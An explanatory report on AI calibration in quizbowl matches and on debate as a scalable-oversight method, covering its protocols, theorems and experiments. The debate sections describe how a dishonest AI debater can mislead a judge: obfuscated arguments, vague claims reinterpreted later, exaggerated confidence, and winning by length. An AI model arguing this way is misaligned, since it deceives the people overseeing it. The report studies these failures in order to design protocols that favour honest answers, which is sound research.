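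QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition* covers more games, played at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at Berkeley and online. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, won all four of its games at MIT, two of three at Berkeley and eight of eleven online. The older GPT-4 won as many games as it lost. Mistral-7b-Instruct, a small open model, won three of five games at MIT and none of its fifteen elsewhere. Two of the human teams at MIT won only one of their combined fourteen games, so Mistral's record there may reflect its opponents more than its ability. GPT-4o also played only 18 games, and its 14 wins are compatible with a true winning rate from about 52% to 94%.

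In May 2026 Boyd-Graber told Carroll, referring to raw accuracy, that the computer is now better than people at answering questions, "and I mean humans who are good at this". As evidence, Carroll cites the computer's higher score on one recent set of questions rather than a new series of matches. A player who knows more answers by the end of the question should usually win, but the result also depends on when each side interrupts.

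### When to interrupt

In the 2026 rules, a correct answer earns ten points. A wrong interruption costs five and locks the whole team out of the question. A player who has confidence p and no opponent can expect

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

points from buzzing. This is positive when p is above one-third, so the player should guess even when the guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

An opponent changes the calculation, because the other team's points count against the player's own. Suppose that after a wrong buzz the opponent hears the rest of the question and answers correctly 90% of the time. A wrong buzz then costs five points plus an average of nine for the opponent, and buzzing is worth

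10p − 14(1 − p) = 24p − 14

in net points. The alternative is to wait for another clue. Suppose this gives the opponent a 50% chance of answering first, which costs ten points, and otherwise brings the player's confidence to 80%. Buzzing at 80% is worth 24 × 0.8 − 14 = 5.2 points, so waiting is worth half of −10 plus half of 5.2, or −2.4. The player should buzz if 24p − 14 is greater than −2.4, which happens when p is above about 48%.

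That threshold depends heavily on how fast the opponent is.

| Chance that the opponent answers first if the player waits | Confidence needed to buzz now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 33% |

A player should wait for the next clue when the opponent is slow, but should risk an answer against a very fast opponent almost as freely as with no opponent. A system that uses one fixed confidence threshold will therefore be too cautious in some matches and too rash in others, even if its confidence is perfectly accurate.

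In a full game, the team that wins a tossup also gets a three-part bonus worth up to 30 points. If each team averages 15 points on a bonus, a correct tossup is worth 25 points instead of ten, so the five-point penalty matters less. With the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls from 48% to about 42%. Once one team has answered wrong, the other can't lose points by guessing, so it should hear the whole question and then always answer.

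All of this assumes that the player's confidence matches its accuracy. A system that reports 60% confidence but is right only 40% of the time will buzz in the 50% case above, and on average it will score two points less than if it had waited. An overconfident system can therefore lose games to opponents that know less.

### What GRACE found about overconfidence

Sung and colleagues built the GRACE dataset from the 2024 matches to measure this problem. Its 243 tossups were written using an interface that showed where GPT-3.5 went wrong. The 93 matches involved 17 human teams and three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct. The researchers count 55 matches between people and a model, though the results by site add up to 56. The rest were between human teams.

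The researchers set a confidence threshold that each model had to reach before it buzzed. They used records of human play on older, ordinary questions to choose the threshold that gave a model the best chance of answering correctly before an average player. The probability of the words in the answer had to be about 97% for the GPT models and about 95% for Mistral. Even with these high thresholds, GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers considerably more often than the human teams did.

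One player remarked that the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it. Some of their wrong answers were the wrong kind of thing entirely, a wilder mistake than any human player made. On a question about Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe".

The best quarter of the human teams had a rate of correct buzzes more than twice that of the best model. This somewhat overstates the human advantage, because the researchers ranked the teams by their number of correct buzzes. A separate survey provides more convincing evidence. Fifteen players wrote down a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz, which allowed the researchers to separate knowledge from judgement. When their guess was correct, people were willing to buzz more than half the time through most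 of the question, while the models stayed below 45%. When the guess was wrong, the models were usually more willing to buzz than people were.

GPT-4o is a partial exception to the finding that people are better calibrated. It had a slightly better ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes than the human players in every subject, and it won most of its matches. The finding is therefore strongest for the best human teams and for the comparison with the other two models.

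To score calibration question by question, Sung and colleagues proposed a measure called CalScore:

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here g is 1 if the model's guess after a clue is correct and −1 if it is wrong, c is the model's confidence, and h is the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. The function r rescales the average to between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better. The factor 1 − h gives most weight to early clues, when a confident wrong answer is most likely to mislead people because they don't yet know the answer.

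Suppose a question has three clues.

| Clue | Model's guess | g | c | h | (1 − h) × g × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | −1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The average is about 0.05. With the simplest rescaling, r(x) = (x + 1)/2, this becomes 0.53, and the CalScore is 0.47. If the model had given its first guess a confidence of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the score would have improved to 0.39. Without the human adjustment, the original answers would have scored 0.37, because the confident third guess would have counted in full.

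CalScore rewards exaggerated confidence, which is a weakness in a measure of calibration. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a clue. On average, g is then 0.2, so the clue contributes 0.2 × c before the human adjustment, and the model scores higher by claiming to be 100% sure than by reporting 60%. The Brier score, an older measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness, doesn't have this problem. The two measures can rank models differently. When Sung and colleagues took confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the best Brier score of six models but came fourth on CalScore.

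The way the researchers measured confidence also affected the ranking. GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-4o when the models stated their confidence in words (0.588 against 0.604, where lower is better), but GPT-4o was ahead when the researchers used word probabilities. In the live matches, a different threshold would have changed the buzzpoints and perhaps the winners, so each result depends on both the model and the organisers' threshold. Because the question writers had worked against GPT-3.5, the questions may be unusually hard for OpenAI's other models.

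GRACE's models are also long out of date, but some of the newest models still guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and reports how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

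Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers and declines the other 20. A model with a low rate can still play quizbowl badly, because a guess with a 40% chance of being right can be worth making. A model that declines whenever it has any doubt would lose many tossups to an opponent that guesses more often.

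### Playing with an AI teammate

In 2025 the Maryland researchers began putting people and AI systems on the same team. Boyd-Graber says in Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* that the aim is to build systems that work well with people instead of just replacing them. The new format also lets a contest organiser measure whether people know when to trust the machine, which isn't possible when people play against machines.

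*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) analysed the two 2025 tournaments, which had 24 games, 23 experienced players in nine teams, and 16 AI systems. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates, with the weakest team choosing first. The systems had nicknames such as Magicarp, so players couldn't tell which company's model was behind each one and had to judge it by its play.

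On tossups, the AI teammates could buzz on their own. A wrong answer lost the team five points and its chance at the question, so the players could mute an AI system for the rest of the game. In one match, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI player buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI player's teammates muted it at once.

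Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. AI buzzes were wrong 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for human buzzes. The teams got 79% of the gain available to an imaginary player who knew every answer in advance. This is an estimate, because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if the AI had not buzzed.

The timing was harder. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came an average of 9.8 questions too soon. Gor and colleagues also report that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, but that doesn't fit their other figures, because the early decisions alone would shift the average by only about 1.8 questions and the late ones would shift it in the other direction.

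The bonus questions were a cleaner experiment because the researchers could compare the same people's answers before and after they saw the AI's suggestions. The human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw each AI teammate's guess, with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer.

| Who answered the bonus parts | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
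| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI teammate, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The whole team | 81.7% |

The whole team did better than the AI systems would have even if someone had always picked the right system for each question. On some questions, discussion led to a correct answer that neither the people nor the AI systems had given at first. A small part of the lead may come from the marking, because a program graded the AI answers while human judges checked answers during the tournament.

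People failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one in 1.7%. Trusting the AI too little was therefore the more common mistake, although Carroll's article describes the problem as people believing in themselves too little. When one AI teammate agreed with people's wrong answer, they rejected the other teammate's correct answer much more often, 64.5% of the time.

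The AI teammates' stated confidence did little to help teams settle disagreements. When teams chose an answer because of the confidence scores, they were right 52.3% of the time. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI teammate said carbon with 93% confidence and the other said nitrogen with 87%. The team correctly stayed with nitrogen. QANTA's account of the 2025 results describes another question on which teams had been discussing Luxembourg, the correct answer, but moved towards the AI suggestions of Bonn and Brussels.

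Players got better with practice. When their AI teammates disagreed, they picked the correct one 27.1% of the time at first, rising to 75.0% over the rounds. But each session lasted about two hours, so the tournaments can't show whether people who work with the same system for months would keep improving or become careless. The questions also targeted known weaknesses of AI systems, which probably made human help more valuable than it would be on ordinary questions.

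### Paying for help and scoring the helper

Under the June 2026 rules, a team that answers a bonus part correctly gets ten points if it hasn't looked at the AI suggestions and five if it has. It can also decline to answer, and gets one point if nobody on the team had the right answer.

Leaving that last option aside, looking at the AI's answer is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the team's chance of being right. With the average figures from 2025, a team would expect 4.3 points per part without looking and 4.1 after looking, so always looking would slightly lower its score. If a team has about an 80% chance of being right after looking, it should look only when its own confidence is below 40%. The rule tests whether people know when they need advice, but it also means that teams will see fewer AI answers, mostly on questions they find hard. An organiser comparing how often people accepted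 advice in 2025 and 2026 has to allow for that.

The 2026 rules give people more control over tossups as well. Players can let an AI teammate buzz by itself, mute it, or buzz on its behalf while watching its confidence. The last option lets a good player correct for an overconfident system while still using its answers.

Organisers also need a way to score AI teammates before the live event. One measure on the competition's leaderboard is the adoption rate, the share of questions on which a player takes the system's answer over their own. QANTA simulates this player with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of a human captain.

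A high adoption rate is a poor sign of a good teammate. The five best systems on the 2026 bonus leaderboard answered 89 to 90% of the parts correctly and had adoption rates of 32 to 34%. Six much weaker systems, which answered 9 to 54% correctly, had adoption rates of 48 to 52%. The strong systems' rates were probably lower because they often gave the same answer as the simulated captain, which left nothing to adopt. The weak systems led the captain to abandon correct answers, and its accuracy fell by 14 to 31 percentage points.

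One of the five, the entry described in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026), had the highest overall score, 0.402. It used GPT-4.1-mini for tossups and GPT-4.1 for bonuses, through the competition's own platform. On early test questions, the tossup system often gave an answer closely related to the right one, such as Bilbo instead of Frodo, or answered a science question based on an isolated number. Das and Provath instructed it not to raise its confidence based on a number alone, and to buzz only when its confidence was at least 90%.

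That threshold is far above the one-third break-even point, but the system needed it because it was overconfident. When it buzzed in the official evaluation, it was right 72.5% of the time, so its stated confidence of 90% was still too high. Precision on the development data rose from 25% to 75% to 100% as the threshold went up, and such round numbers suggest that the threshold was based on only a handful of questions.

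The leaderboard's calibration measure wouldn't have discouraged this overconfidence. It averages the gap between a system's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system that is right 70% of the time has an average gap of 0.42 if it always reports 70% confidence, but only 0.30 if it always reports 100%, so overconfidence makes it look better calibrated, as it does with CalScore.

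The most useful column is the one QANTA calls "effect", the captain's accuracy with the AI teammate minus its accuracy alone. Das and Provath's system raised the captain's accuracy by 16.4 percentage points, while the weak systems with high adoption rates all lowered it. But the captain is simulated by GPT-4o-mini, which may respond to explanations differently from a person, so a system tuned to help it still needs to be tested with people. Gor and colleagues found that human players were drawn to explanations that quoted the question, although the quality of the reasoning was a better guide to whether an answer was right.

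## Setting the rules of a debate

The rules of a trivia match mainly need to keep the competition fair, while the rules of a debate also have to make the truth easier to defend than a falsehood. Most current debate designs go back to the 2018 proposal "AI Safety via Debate".

### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI systems, decided by a human judge. Both systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Developers would train a system by having it debate copies of itself, and afterwards it could answer questions without a debate.

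In one example, Alice and Bob advise the judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, because each debater uses only the strongest reply available. This keeps the debate short, since it follows a single line through all the possible arguments. If both debaters are good, the outcome of that line is evidence about the lines they didn't follow.

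The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training a system to win should also make it honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and worry, for instance, that judges will stick to what they already believed or lose track of a long debate.

### What a judge can decide with help

The theoretical case for debate uses an analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In this analogy, the human judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

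This judge alone can answer the questions in a class called P, such as whether a completed sudoku grid follows the rules. If a more powerful system proposes solutions for the judge to check, the judge can also answer the questions in the class NP, such as whether a gigantic sudoku has a solution, which may take far too long to find but is easy to check.

A judge can decide harder questions with two debaters than with one. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. No single sequence of moves proves it, because the opponent could have played differently. But if two perfect players finish the game, the judge only has to check that they follow the rules and then count the score. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the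 class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a debate narrows a large claim to one step the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes from 1 to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to 173. At least one count is wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one and Alice splits that half the same way.

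| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 897 to 1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 1,007 only, after ten splits | 1 | 0 |

Alice finally claims that 1,007 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 19 × 53, so Bob wins. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick. A range a million times larger would need about 20 more splits, but the judge would still test only one number for primality.

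Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and people aren't programs. It also requires Bob to know the true count for every range. This demanding requirement later turned out to be the proposal's main theoretical weakness.

### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 couldn't hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones.

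| Condition | Judge correct, 4 pixels | Judge correct, 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar commits to one wrong digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Making the debaters commit to their answers first made a big difference. Without that rule, the liar could choose whichever wrong digit fit the pixels already revealed. Many later designs have the same rule.

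These results are early evidence that an honest debater can have an advantage. But the judge saw random pixels in one condition and carefully chosen ones in the others, so some of the improvement may come from better pixels rather than the contest. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of a real debate, which is dealing with false statements, because every pixel shown to the judge was accurate.

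### Choosing the rules

A designer first has to decide who picks the positions. Irving and colleagues let debaters defend whatever they like, so that no one has to lie. Experimenters usually assign positions, because they need someone to defend the wrong answer to find out whether the right one has an advantage. Assigning positions also lets them repeat a debate with the sides exchanged. But models given opposing sides may drift towards the same position in different words if they were trained to be truthful. To prevent this, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its side.

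Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent argues for the other. This is closer to real supervision, where the main worry is wrong answers that a system chooses itself.

The order of speeches matters too. When debaters alternate, each can reply directly to the last speech, but one of them gets the final word. In the six-pixel digit debates with a commitment, the honest program won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Sequential speeches can also bias a judge towards the second speaker, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments* and Elasky and colleagues both use simultaneous rounds, in which debaters see each other's speeches only after the round ends. But neither debater can answer the other's final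 speech, so either can save a dubious claim for the end. A designer could tell the judge to ignore new claims in the last round.

In theory, more rounds let the judge decide harder questions, as in the prime-counting debate, which needed ten splits. But experimenters often use two or three rounds, and both Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues found that changing the number had little effect. One likely reason is that free-form debates rarely narrow a dispute as strictly as the prime-counting game does. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for a verdict after each statement. If every new statement still changes the verdict near the end, the debate is too short or isn't working.

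Word limits help human judges stay attentive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* gives each debater three speeches of up to 100 words. Short statements also leave a manipulative system less room to sway the judge before its opponent can object. They also stop a debater from winning by length, as the critic did in the training runs described earlier. But a limit that is too tight hurts the side with the more complicated case, which is sometimes the side telling the truth.

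Some designs let the judge ask questions. This helps if the judge knows what to ask, but Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in a preliminary test and left questions out. The debaters can question each other instead. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could say something vague and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their solution for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the system saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, so it can't adapt its explanation to suit.

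Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring of uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so on average it falls behind the honest debater by 0.09 points per claim.

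The judge also needs reliable evidence. In several of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the debaters can read an article that the judge can't see, and a program checks that every passage they quote appears in it. A genuine quotation can still mislead out of context, so the opponent has to supply the missing context.

Hiding the article from the judge is an easy way to give debaters more knowledge than the judge, but the debate may then help simply because it passes on text the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues point out that future systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning, so they included mathematics and logic tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. An organiser who wants to know whether debate can help people check code, for example, should let the judge see the code.

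Many tasks have no natural pair of opposing answers. Kenton and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into debates by pairing the right answer with a random wrong one, but that doesn't work for a newly written program. In a proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer and a second model assesses it. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic decides whether to agree, and the judge rules on whether the answer is correct. A critic that is free to agree doesn't have to invent faults in good work. But the format is of little use if the critic can't spot errors better than the judge can.

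### What to compare debate with

Researchers usually test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one system argues unopposed for one answer, often while the judge asks it questions. In the standard version, experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

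Whether the consultant is assigned an answer or chooses one can decide whether debate or consultancy looks better. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In standard consultancy, where the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, the judge's accuracy averages 50%, the same as guessing. In open consultancy, if the consultant chooses the right answer 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, although the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A debate format with 65% accuracy would beat standard consultancy by 15 points but lose to open consultancy by nine.

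Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They use it to simulate the worst case for training with human feedback, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline, which is fairer for testing whether adding a critic helps.

Open consultancy can make a judge who believes everything, like the one Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagined, look better than it is. Organisers can check for this by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for cases where the consultant chose correctly and cases where it didn't. They should also test the judge with no help. Because a debate uses two models, a strict comparison gives consultancy the same amount of computing. Elasky and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests by adding a second, independent consultant.

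### Long arguments with hidden flaws

Bob won the prime-counting debate because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and Christiano found that a debater often can't find the error in the other side's argument, even when its conclusion is plainly wrong. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors, but nobody has found them. Suppose Alice argues that it has none. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without finding out where a factor lies. He guesses a range, Alice divides it again, and the debate almost certainly ends on a number that isn't a factor. Alice therefore wins with a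 false argument, although she doesn't know where its flaw is either.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a dishonest debater can say that a long, correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as Bob truthfully said of Alice's. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is fine.

Barnes and Christiano offer the factoring case only as an illustration. Bob might persuade a judge that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in the test. The problem was more serious in their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, including one about icebergs. To construct one, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue for that claim, say that it implies their answer, and repeat. Eventually they are either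 defending something true or relying on a series of false claims that nobody has challenged.

Honest arguments on the same questions were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. To favour the honest side on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to find any flaw in it, so it must be short, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong.

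### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the first debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. The second debater points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice's trick with RSA-2048 fails under this rule because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

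The method is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and an honest debater need only a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. It assumes that a complete argument of manageable length exists, that the first debater can produce it, and that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately.

Human judgements vary, so a debater may have to predict what share of people would agree with a step in its argument. For example, a system reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn might leave one study out and predict that 75% of people would call that study's method flawed. If its opponent objects, the organisers ask human raters whether the method is flawed. The system wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

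This version also assumes that small errors in these predictions don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of reaching a given conclusion must change by at most K points, and K must stay small even when the argument is long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements then depends on K² and not on the argument's length. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

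The number of ratings doesn't grow, but it can still be huge. When K is 1, the judge in the published procedure uses about 20 million ratings to estimate, to within 1/600, the share of people who agree. Proofs tend to use larger constants than necessary, but even an ordinary poll would need hundreds of thousands of ratings for that precision. A practical version would have to accept a much weaker guarantee.

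A more basic limit is that the argument must be complete. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may have a short justification that another AI could follow, while the version a person could check is too long to write.

### Betting on the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims but no longer requires the second debater to find the false part. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim a person can judge. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is wrong.

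Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets points at the start based on how likely Bob thinks her overall answer is, but Bob can rate it as unlikely without knowing where the flaw is, so an obfuscated argument doesn't help her.

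The protocol works for honest provers only if they know the answer to every subclaim and can find a stable way to divide the claim. In a stable division, small changes to the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning the conclusion would require a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, to change sides, which gives ρ = 4. If the conclusion depended on every one of 100 studies being right, ρ would be 100.

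Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least a certain score, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average score using comparable computing power. So a prover trained until neither side can improve should answer nearly all questions correctly. If no stable argument exists, the judge may reject a true answer, but the protocol still doesn't reward false ones.

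These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. The estimator's best strategy also depends on the prover's, which could make training difficult. And because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, the computation he needs includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten.

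The original main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new proof.

### How much a person has to check

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide correctly. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) the judge must read from the question and the debate together.

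The method resembles doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob gives the location of a mistake. The judge reads the location, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a trillion steps, that is about 43 bits, most of which give the location.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum when the answer depends on all million bits. The number of queries guaranteed to be enough under their method rises very slowly with the length of the computation. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake and obfuscated arguments don't arise.

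*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out how much is lost when Bob can't find the mistake. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too much on a few of them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

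Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and everyone agrees that a majority settles it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those, and ten separate picks would catch her about 95% of the time. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could overturn the majority, and she would lose for relying on too delicate an argument.

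Bob's chance of success shrinks with each level of the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run catches a false claim at least one time in 64, so about 190 runs are enough to catch it 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything at the bottom of a three-level argument would take about 970,000 checks.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions. For any such protocol, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to ρ multiplied by itself once for each level.

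Sampling therefore saves no work on a long mathematical proof that fails if any one step is wrong, because ρ is then as large as the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

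## Testing whether the judge of a debate finds the truth

The theorems about debate assume near-perfect debaters and a judge who rarely errs. To test real debaters and judges, researchers have a strong model debate questions with known answers and count how often a weaker judge picks the right answer. The debaters in these experiments were chat models following a prompt or, in the earliest work, people, and none had been trained to debate.

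A judge's accuracy after a debate doesn't by itself show whether the debate helped, because a judge who gets 85% right may already have known 85% of the answers. So researchers also test the judge with no help, and with consultancy, in which one system argues unopposed. If the judge is no more accurate with debate than with no help, there is little reason to run the debate. If debate beats no help but not consultancy, hearing a knowledgeable model may have helped the judge, but hearing an opponent may not have.

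### What accuracy hides

In a proposer-critic debate, the judge reads one proposed answer and decides whether it is right. Strong models get most answers right, so a judge can score well by approving everything. Suppose two judges each rule on 100 answers, 80 of which are right.

| Judge | Right answers approved (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
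| Approves everything | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Checks each answer | 66 | 14 | 80% | 0.73 |

The first judge catches no errors, while the second catches most of them but rejects some good work. Accuracy can't tell them apart, so Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which scores the two kinds of answer separately and gives them equal weight. The score for each kind is

F1 = 2h/(2h + m)

where h is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labelled correctly, and m is the judge's total number of wrong verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The first judge gets 0.89 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, while the second gets 0.87 and 0.58.

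Macro-F1 and accuracy can change by different amounts. In one of Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate cut the judge's error rate from 19.5% to 12.1%, which raised accuracy by about 7 points, while macro-F1 rose by 14. Plain accuracy is a safe measure when debaters argue for two assigned answers and the right one appears equally often on each side, because a judge who always picks the same side then scores 50%.

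### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments. They had people write arguments for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Other people, who didn't have time to read the whole text, judged the arguments. One or two rounds of argument didn't make the judges more accurate, but well-chosen excerpts from the text did.

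A year later Julian Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges completely and used stronger human debaters, who could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got the method to work with better models. Model judges scored 48% without help and 76% after reading a debate, while human judges went from 60% to 88%.

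Some of these large gains may come from the quotations, which gave the judges text they lacked. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate with and without a hidden article. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debate them before four judge models. On the datasets with a hidden article, three of the four judges did better after a debate than with no help. But every judge did best when it read the article itself, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the quotations.

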